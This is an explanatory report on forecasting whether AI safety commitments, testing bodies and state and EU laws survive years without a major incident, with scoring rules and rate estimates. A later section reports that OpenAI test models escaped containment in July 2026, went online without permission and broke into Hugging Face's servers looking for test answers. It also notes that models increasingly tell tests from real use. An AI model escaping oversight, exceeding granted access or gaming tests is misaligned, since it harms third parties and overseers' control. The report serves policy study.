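# Will AI Safety Commitments Survive Several Quiet Years? How to Forecast It and How to Improve the Odds

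## The AI safety commitments in force at the end of 2026

An AI safety commitment is a promise, a budget, a team or a legal duty meant to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Companies and governments have made many of them since 2023. They address the risk that an AI system might help an amateur make a biological weapon, break into the computers that run a power grid, or act against its operators' instructions in ways they cannot stop. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that current US state bills set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

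Safety commitments take time and money every year. Testing can delay product launches, and companies have to pay safety researchers and auditors. The benefit is harder to see, because the absence of a disaster doesn't show whether testing prevented one or none was coming.

### Terms and working practice

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) are the main American frontier developers. Laws need a more precise definition, so legislators usually set a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois uses the same revenue threshold,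 according to *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, especially what could cause serious harm. Testers may check whether a model can break into a mock company network unaided, or compare how far novices get with a laboratory task with and without the model's help. The results can change a release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The report also warns that such testing has become harder to trust because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

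A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models and for acting when they become dangerous. Most frameworks follow an if-then pattern, in which the developer names a dangerous capability in advance, tests each new model for it, and promises specific safeguards if a model has it. Those safeguards might be filtering users' requests, delaying the release, or better protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

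The safety team designs these tests, runs them, writes up the results and advises on release. A framework's effectiveness depends largely on this team, because a rule tied to a test result does nothing if nobody has the time or computing power to run the test.

### Three kinds of commitment

Commitments differ in who can end them, by what act, and whether anyone outside would notice.

Company promises include the safety frameworks and any pledge that a company signs with others. The company's executives or board can end a promise by publishing a new version of the document without it, and outsiders can then compare the two versions. But the company can also stop following a promise without changing the text, in which case only insiders may know for some time.

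Cuts to funding and staff for testing and safety work can be harder to detect. An executive can move researchers to product work, leave vacancies open, or give testers a few days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get, all without an announcement. Companies also seldom publish what they spend on safety. Government testing bodies are easier to track because their funding appears in public budgets, although a minister can change what they work on without changing the budget.

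Statutory oversight means duties that a legislature has written into law and that a public authority enforces. The legislature can repeal or weaken the law in a recorded vote, and a court can strike it down. In the United States, Congress can also preempt state law, which means overriding it with federal law, as some proposals now in Washington would do. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. All of these acts leave a public record, but a law can also go unenforced for years with hardly any record if officials bring no cases.

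### What the companies have promised

Anthropic published the first of the main company frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such frameworks. CSIS counts 20 signatories. Meta and xAI published theirs in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework that year. The frameworks have no expiry date, but companies can revise their own at any time, and some have already loosened theirs.

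The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. The Accord's four voluntary steps cover internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, staff with enough authority to oversee those controls, an independent outside auditor to judge whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to read the internal and external reports. The companies were already doing or had already promised some of this, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The text allows for later legislation: "it may make sense to codify these steps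 into laws and regulations."

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, as Duball pointed out at the time in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The Accord itself set no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those set on 3 December 2026, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies only "will aim to" hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance, according to the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for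 external auditor*.

Most of these commitments are actions with set dates that an outsider could check, which is more than many earlier pledges offered. But the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, and the announced schedule stops at the end of January. All six could meet every deadline without outsiders learning whether any control works. The Accord also has no timetable yet for 2028 or 2029, when the alarm that led to it may have faded.

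The task force also has a short horizon. It adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The window closes around 12 February 2027. One working group looks after the Accord, and another official is building a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and similar failures. The task force did not take up new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

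### Who tests for the government

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and was formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. Both test models that companies agree to share. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the new agreements as a sharp change of approach for this White House.

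Governments created both bodies by executive decision and can reorganise them the same way. Closing one would make news, but a company probably would not attract coverage if it shared its models with them later or gave them less access.

The government has not published the text of one more federal arrangement. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The administration briefly considered mandatory review of such models before release, but settled in June on an executive order with a voluntary scheme under which companies can give the government early access. The order also called for a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).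 The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, noted that officials reportedly finished the scheme's text in early August and declined to publish it. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by the advocacy group ARI, asks for its release. Until then, outsiders have no text to check later changes against.

### What the law requires

Three states have frontier AI laws, but at the end of 2026 only California's is fully in operation. Governor Newsom signed that law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and report serious safety incidents to the state. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including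 a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Safety commitments that companies could once drop without telling anyone therefore now have some legal force in California, although a developer still writes its own framework and can weaken it if it explains why.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar in substance to the California law and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

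The Illinois law, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, made the state the first to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Legislators in California and New York had considered compulsory outside review but dropped it. In Illinois, whistleblower and disclosure duties begin on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not begin until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill that lawmakers sent to the governor gave the attorney general sole power to seek penalties, up to $3 million per violation, and did not allow private citizens to sue (Rewind 93.5, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Fees from developers are to cover the cost of administering the law. The audit requirement is therefore still untested, and its effect will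 depend largely on the attorney general's priorities.

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers of the largest models must evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's figure, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. CSIS judges that the European rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

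Despite these differences, all nine texts that CSIS compared include the same four duties: to have a safety framework, assess risks, reduce them, and publish at least part of the framework. The more demanding proposals failed, including California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the ones that passed resemble what leading companies already did. The laws are therefore easy to follow for now, but they have hardly been tested on a company that wants to do less.

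| Commitment | What it requires | Does it bind? | Expiry or next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks (from 2023) | Test models; apply safeguards at stated thresholds | Not by themselves; SB 53 adds legal force in California | No expiry; the company decides, with a yearly review under SB 53 |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Publish a safety framework | No | No expiry |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, safety team, outside auditor, board committee | No | Deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
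| Federal early-access scheme (June 2026 order) | Early government access to the most capable models | No | Text unpublished |
| CAISI (US) | Tests models before release, by agreement | No | Yearly budget decisions in Congress |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Tests models and researches risks | No | Government spending reviews |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No expiry |
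| New York RAISE Act (December 2025) | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | No expiry |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (July 2026) | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Yes, in stages | Framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (2024) | Document models; for the largest, evaluate, reduce risk and report incidents | Yes, since August 2025 | Commission review due by August 2029, then every four years |

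### The question

Many of these commitments were made in moments of alarm. The first frameworks appeared in 2023, when safety was a top priority for governments and developers. The June 2026 order followed Mythos. The companies signed the Accord when, according to Duball, concern had become acute after a series of AI security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California and New York fit the pattern less well, since they legislated in 2025 while the federal government was trying to stop states from doing so.

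If the next several years bring no disaster, will the commitments, safety teams and laws still change what developers do? Audits would still cost money, tests would still delay launches, and many of the people who signed the commitments would have moved on to other jobs.

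## Defining "quiet", "major incident" and "survive" so that a forecast can be scored

Nobody can answer the question yes or no as it stands, because two people could watch the same five years and disagree about whether a major incident had happened, or whether an institute with a new name and half its old budget had survived. A forecaster has to define these terms in advance, because afterwards it is tempting to choose the definitions that make the forecast look right.

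Clear questions also make it possible to score forecasts. A common method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

### The harm threshold

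American frontier AI laws define catastrophe in nearly the same way. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers the risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, use the same numbers. Davis Wright Tremaine call the Illinois definition virtually identical.

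Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an event with 20 dead and 35 seriously injured would meet the threshold. Thousands of separate AI-assisted frauds would not, even if they cost $2 billion in total, because they are not a single incident. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight"; or evading the control of its developer or user. All these texts exclude lawful activity of the federal government, which matters a good deal for 2026.

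### Whether 2026 was quiet

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in Minab. The research group Airwars puts the toll at 157 to 168 dead and 95 to 111 injured, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). This toll is far above any of the numerical thresholds.

AI's part in the strike is harder to establish. The US military was using Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Maven had included the school among its recommended targets, and some staff trusted its recommendations too much. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others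 who blame people. The Los Angeles Times traced the error to an analyst's 2019 note that never reached the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. These accounts are compatible, because the mistake may have begun in an old record and the software may then have passed it on before anyone checked it.

Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven, but the company's chief executive said in June that he did not know what role it had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The Pentagon has not published its findings.

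The strike probably doesn't count under SB 53's full definition, because a person seems to have made the final decision. Someone could still argue that the oversight was not "meaningful", since Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The federal exclusion might not apply, because it covers only lawful activity and a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

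Digital Journal's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (August 2026) described recent cyberattacks that two OpenAI models carried out autonomously. Such attacks are near misses unless they cause mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The laws also have a lower category, the "critical safety incident", which developers must report. In California and New York, loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so the attacks could qualify under the bill but not under the state laws.

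| Rule | What decides it | Was 2026 quiet? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's full definition of catastrophe | Whether human review at Minab was "meaningful" | Probably yes |
| Same numbers, any material contribution by AI, military operations included | Whether Maven contributed materially at Minab | Probably no |
| Same numbers, military operations excluded | Minab falls outside the rule | Yes |
| No "critical safety incident" as the FRONTIER Act defines it | Whether the OpenAI attacks involved loss of control | Probably no |

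The third rule is the most practical for forecasting safety commitments. Under it, a major incident is a single event, outside military operations, in which an AI system materially contributed to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. This definition drops the laws' list of three routes because a disaster by another route would alarm the public just as much. It also excludes all military operations, lawful or not, because courts could take years to decide which were lawful.

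Excluding military operations removes what may be the deadliest AI-related event of the year, so a forecaster should also publish a second count that includes them. If no other event since 2023 qualifies, the main count is zero major incidents in four years and the second is zero or one, depending on whether Minab qualifies. With so few years of data, one event greatly changes any estimate of how often such incidents happen.

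If an official investigation or a court reports within a year of the event, its findings should settle what AI contributed. Otherwise, three judges chosen before the forecast opens should vote on the published evidence, so that a government could not keep a year "quiet" by withholding its own report. The judges can find candidate events in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. The annual official incident reports due in California from 2027 and in New York from 2028 will help less, because they give only anonymised totals.

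### Survival in form and in effect

A commitment survives in form if the rule, team or body still exists on paper. It survives in effect if it still has the money, staff, authority and enforcement to change what developers do. Forecasters need to score the two separately for every commitment, because an unfunded office can remain on paper for years.

For budgets, the basic measure is real (inflation-adjusted) spending. A second is real spending per frontier model released, because a testing body has more to do when companies release more models. Suppose a body spends $10 million in a year when developers release five frontier models. Five years later it still spends $10 million, but prices have risen 3% a year and developers release 15 models. Real spending has fallen by 14%, to about $8.6 million, while real spending per model has fallen by 71%, from $2 million to about $575,000. Some of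 the fall in spending per model may be harmless if automation has made tests cheaper, so that measure should have a looser limit. Reasonable limits are a fall of 25% in real spending and 50% in real spending per model. Both numbers are judgement calls, and the forecaster has to fix them before seeing the data.

SB 53 makes frontier models easier to count because developers must publish a transparency report, including the release date, with every new or substantially modified model.

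A safety team's share of company headcount is more informative than its size. If a company grows from 1,500 to 6,000 people while its safety team grows from 60 to 120, the safety share falls from 4% to 2% even though the team has doubled in size. SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish these figures, and people can disagree about whether a team still exists after a reorganisation, as they do about OpenAI's preparedness team.

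The other measure for a team is its authority to delay a release, as shown by a written rule that gives it this power and a recent case in which it used it. SB 53 makes the rule easier to check because large developers must publish how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The lack of a recent case is weaker evidence that a team lacks authority than the lack of a rule, since the team may have had no reason to delay a release.

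A law survives in effect only if it is in force, funded and enforced. Forecasters have to judge "in force" separately for each duty, because some of the Illinois act's duties start a year after the others. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would move the three states' frontier safety rules to the federal level, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The state laws would then end in form even if their duties continued in effect. SB 53 lets federal incident-reporting rules stand in for California's if they are "substantially equivalent" or stricter, and forecasters can apply the same test to the other duties.

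Funding is easiest to check in New York, where large developers must pay part of the new oversight office's costs. If the office stops collecting the money or loses its staff, the law has lost much of its effect.

Enforcement is harder to judge, because a year without fines could mean full compliance or no checking. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The paper comes from an advocacy group, but the text of the law supports this point. Forecasters should therefore also look for other signs of official work, such as public investigations and the annual reports the law requires.

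### The two renamed institutes

In 2025 the British and American AI Safety Institutes both dropped "safety" from their names. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) treats this as part of a wider shift in political attention from AI's risks to its benefits. The British institute became the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had pledged to study bias and misinformation. Months later the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and was newly tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

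Kraus acknowledges that the British change might be mostly branding. Both bodies kept testing models, and CAISI has since reached agreements with more developers. Kraus gives no staff or spending figures for either body after its renaming, so the scores for effect are provisional.

Under a successor rule, a body survives a change of form if, within six months, a successor under any name has taken over its testing work and its agreements with companies. Both bodies meet this test.

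| | AI Security Institute (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Survived in form? | Yes | Yes |
| Mandate | Narrower: no focus on bias or free speech | Still tests models; also opposes foreign regulation |
| Access to models | Continues by agreement | Wider since May 2026 |
| Staff and real spending | Not yet scored | Not yet scored |
| Survived in effect? | Provisionally yes | Provisionally yes |

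The commitments at issue here concern serious harm from advanced AI, and the British institute continued its work on that. Someone who mainly wanted government research on bias could still reasonably say that the institute had failed. If either body's real spending or staff fell by more than a quarter, its provisional score would reverse.

### Faults that spoil a question

One common mistake is to leave it to personal judgment whether a renamed body has survived. Critics of a government will see a closure where its supporters see a rebranding. A successor rule avoids this dispute by defining when a renamed body counts as the same one.

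Thresholds can also change. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version of SB 53 that set the threshold at more than 100 people, and New York's original bill set it at 100 or more, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025). Both final laws set it at more than 50, so an event with 70 victims would count under them but not under the earlier versions. A forecast question should state its threshold in full, because an amendment could change what "as defined in SB 53" means.

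A law can also stay in force, with funding and active enforcement, while covering fewer and fewer developers, because the thresholds for who must comply can change. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let an official raise the computing and revenue thresholds by regulation. Forecast questions about a law should therefore name the companies it is expected to cover.

Some questions are poor measures of whether safety commitments survive because the answer will be yes whatever happens. OpenAI will always answer yes to "Will OpenAI remain committed to safety?" "Will the company have a safety framework?" is hardly better while California requires one and lets the developer write it. A question needs rewriting if it is difficult to describe a plausible future in which the answer would be no.

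### Three model questions

Each question below covers 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031. If a major incident happens in that period, the question is void, because it is only about quiet years. The forecaster should still record the state of the commitment just before the incident.

The question about company promises is whether at least three of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI will have kept their safety frameworks in effect on 31 December 2031. The forecaster saves a copy of each framework on 1 January 2027 and lists the dangers it covers. A company passes if its framework at the end of 2031 still requires, for every danger on the list, a test before release and a specific safeguard if the result is bad. Its transparency reports for 2031 must also summarise the results of those tests. Survival in form requires only a published framework. Three judges who don't know the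 forecasts compare the texts. If a company has merged or changed its name, its successor takes its place.

The question on funding and staff is *whether CAISI or its successor will spend at least 75% as much in fiscal year 2031 as in 2027, and at least 50% as much per frontier model, after adjusting for inflation*. The spending figures come from the Commerce Department's budget documents, which should show actual spending for 2031 by early 2032, and the inflation adjustment uses the official price index for US gross domestic product. Only money spent counts. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, but an authorisation only permits Congress to provide the money. The number of models comes from the five companies' transparency reports for 2027 and 2031. If the department publishes no separate figure for CAISI, the forecaster files a freedom-of-information request,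 and the question is void if no answer arrives by the end of 2032. For survival in form, CAISI or its successor only has to exist on 31 December 2031.

The statutory oversight question asks whether, on 31 December 2031, California will still require the same five companies to publish and follow a safety framework, and whether the state will have enforced that duty. The first half measures survival in form, which judges can settle from the state's online legal code and court records. The second half measures survival in effect. For a yes, California's Office of Emergency Services must have published its incident reports for both 2030 and 2031, and the attorney general must have brought at least one case, reached one settlement or publicly confirmed one investigation under the law since the start of 2027. If an equivalent or stricter federal duty has replaced California's, the answer on form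 is no, and the judges assess effect using the same kinds of reports and cases from the federal enforcer.

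## Estimating the chance of a quiet spell and what it would show about risk

All three model questions become void if a major incident happens before the end of 2031, so a forecaster needs to estimate the chance of one. The same calculation shows how much anyone could learn about the danger from five years without a disaster.

### The arithmetic of quiet years

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which treats incidents as independent events that happen at some average rate. If the rate is λ incidents a year, the chance of none in t years is e<sup>−λt</sup>, where e is about 2.718. At 0.3 major incidents a year, or three a decade, the chance of one quiet year is about 74%, and the chance of five in a row is e<sup>−1.5</sup>, or about 22%. At 0.1 a year, the chance of five quiet years is about 61%.

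Nobody knows the true rate, and putting a best guess into the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks 0.1 and 0.3 incidents a year are equally likely. The average rate, 0.2, gives a 37% chance of five quiet years. The right method is to calculate the chance under each rate and average the results, which gives 41%. The error grows with the uncertainty. If the two equally likely rates are 0.02 and 1, using the average rate gives 8% and the right method gives 46%.

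Incidents may also cluster, since one flaw in a widely used model could cause several disasters within weeks. If incidents cluster but their average rate stays the same, more years pass without one.

### What forecasters expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests). In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of one by the end of 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters also gave a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031, but that figure appears to assume that one happens by 2050. If so, the experts' overall chance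 by 2031 is about 0.62 × 0.25, or 16%, which is roughly 0.03 events a year. If not, the rate is nearer 0.05.

Online forecasters have been far more pessimistic. In October 2025, Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, showed an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage before 2032. Users betting play money on a similar Manifold question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, gave a 25% chance of such an incident by the end of 2026 and 71% by the end of 2030.

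| Forecast | Event | Implied rate per year | Implied chance of five quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 0.03 | 86% |
| Metaculus | AI malfunction with 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage | 0.26 | 27% |
| Manifold | Incident directly caused by AI with $1 billion in damage, counting each death as $10 million | 0.24 | 31% |

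Part of the gap probably comes from the money threshold, which is a hundred times higher in the expert survey. None of the three events quite matches a major incident as defined here. The experts were thinking partly of military systems, which the main definition leaves out. Metaculus counts economic damage, which is broader than property damage. But as the LessWrong post *probability of ai caused disaster* explains, it excludes disasters in which the AI did what a person told it to do or a person failed to monitor it. A terrorist attack planned with a chatbot would therefore not count.

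The post also gives a reason to be careful with small markets. On one set of Manifold questions with few traders, the forecast chance of a disaster killing at least 10,000 people was 56%, and the chance of one killing at least 1,000 was 55%. The first number can't be higher than the second, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report even gloomier estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. This was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these risks, the panel estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no new measures. A catastrophe meant, for example,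 more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy.

If those 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or 15%. But they overlap heavily, and Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. People also tend to give a higher total when asked about the parts of a risk one at a time. The study is therefore more useful for ranking risks than for estimating a rate.

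All these forecasts will soon be out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several AI models forecast catastrophic risks in close to real time, so it may show changes in the outlook between surveys.

### The near miss of July 2026

The clearest near miss of 2026 happened during OpenAI's internal tests of how well its models could hack. The tests ran with weaker safeguards than its public products. OpenAI had meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got out. Over several days in July, they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, looking for answers to the test. No one had told them to attack another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to an unreleased research model.

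The intruders ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. The company was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' or partners' data. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data. Neither account mentions injuries or damage close to $1 billion, so July 2026 counts as quiet under the main definition.

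OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and delayed some of its training runs. Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for AI containment language in the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp how much the models were doing. OpenAI's monitoring led it to the attack on Hugging Face only on 19 and 20 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in without knowing whose models were responsible. If the target had been a company with weaker defences, outsiders might have heard about the attack much later or never.

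Another way to estimate the rate of major incidents is to multiply the number of near misses a year by the chance that a near miss becomes a major incident. If something like the July attack happens once a year and one in ten such events would become a major incident, the rate is 0.1 a year. At three in ten, it is 0.3. Nobody has measured that chance. In July the harm stayed small partly because Hugging Face caught the intrusion within days, and partly because the models were only looking for test answers. Someone with the same access who wanted to corrupt widely used software could have done much more damage. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that AI's boosters and its fiercest critics now agree that cyber disruptions will become a normal part of life.

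Rates of 0.1 and 0.3 events a year are therefore a reasonable low case and high case. The expert survey points to a rate below that range, but its money threshold is much higher. The two online forecasts fall near the top of the range. If no event outside military operations has crossed the threshold since 2023, those four years are consistent with both cases, since four years without an event have a 67% chance at the low rate and a 30% chance at the high rate. The forecasters already knew about most of those years, so adjusting the estimate for them again would count the same evidence twice.

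With equal weight on each case, the chance that 2027 to 2031 will be quiet is 41%, as calculated above, so the three model questions are more likely than not to end void. A forecaster who wants a score should also write two-year versions, which have about a 68% chance of running to the end.

### What five quiet years would prove

If the five years pass without a major incident, the statistical "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the yearly rate of such incidents. After n years with no events, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. This follows from the Poisson formula, because e<sup>−3</sup> is about 5%.

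After five years without a disaster, the upper limit on the disaster rate is 0.6 a year. At that rate, a forecaster would expect three disasters in that time, and there would still be a one in twenty chance of seeing none. Including the four years from 2023 to 2026 lowers the limit to 0.33. Lowering it to 0.1 would take 30 disaster-free years in total.

The rule gives only an upper limit. For a best estimate, the forecaster needs Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting probability of each case by the chance of the evidence in that case, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The low case has a starting probability of 50% and a 61% chance of five quiet years, so its product is 0.303. The high case has the same starting probability but only a 22% chance of five quiet years, so its product is 0.112. The two products add up to 0.415, so the updated probability of the low case is 0.303 /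 0.415, or 73%.

After five quiet years, the forecaster's confidence in the low case has risen from 50% to 73%. The expected rate has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.15 a year, and the chance that the next five years will also be quiet has risen from 41% to 50%. This is evidence of lower risk and could justify spending somewhat less on precautions, but it is far from showing that the danger was imaginary.

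Quiet years are much stronger evidence against very high estimates of risk. Someone who had thought rates of 0.1 incidents a year and one a year equally likely would have to lower the probability of the higher rate to about 1% after the quiet spell.

### When the risk rises every year

This calculation assumes a constant rate, but the AI models of 2031 will be more capable than those of 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones that anyone can run, to soon match the abilities used in the July attack. Defenders are improving too: Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely by using AI, and did in hours what would usually have taken days.

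If the rate of incidents grows but the expected number over the first five years is still 0.5 in the low case and 1.5 in the high case, the only change is that the risk shifts towards the later years. Five quiet years are exactly as likely as they were with a constant rate, so the forecaster again ends up 73% confident in the low case.

| Yearly change in risk | Expected rate in year 1 | Expected rate in year 6, after five quiet years | Chance that years 6 to 10 are also quiet |
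|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 10% | 0.24 | 0.11 | 66% |
| Constant | 0.20 | 0.15 | 50% |
| Rises 10% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 35% |
| Rises 25% | 0.12 | 0.29 | 16% |

With risk rising 25% a year, the expected rate in year 6 is more than double the rate in year 1, even after the forecaster has correctly updated on five clean years. Most of that evidence comes from weaker models. At year 6's level of risk, the five years count as only about 2.7 years of evidence, so the rule of three allows a rate of up to 1.1 a year instead of 0.6.

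The record of smaller incidents could help show whether the risk is rising, but it is hard to interpret. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025), using data from the OECD's monitor, projects anything from a decline in reported AI incidents by 2030 to more than 2,500 a month, depending on how closely governments supervise the technology. Counts can also miss changes in severity. For driverless vehicles between 2014 and 2025, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the number of incidents had levelled off while a severity-weighted measure still seemed to be rising, though the evidence for that rise is weak (p = 0.078) and 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor.

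Damage can also mount without any single event crossing the threshold. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

### The case for relaxing rules after quiet

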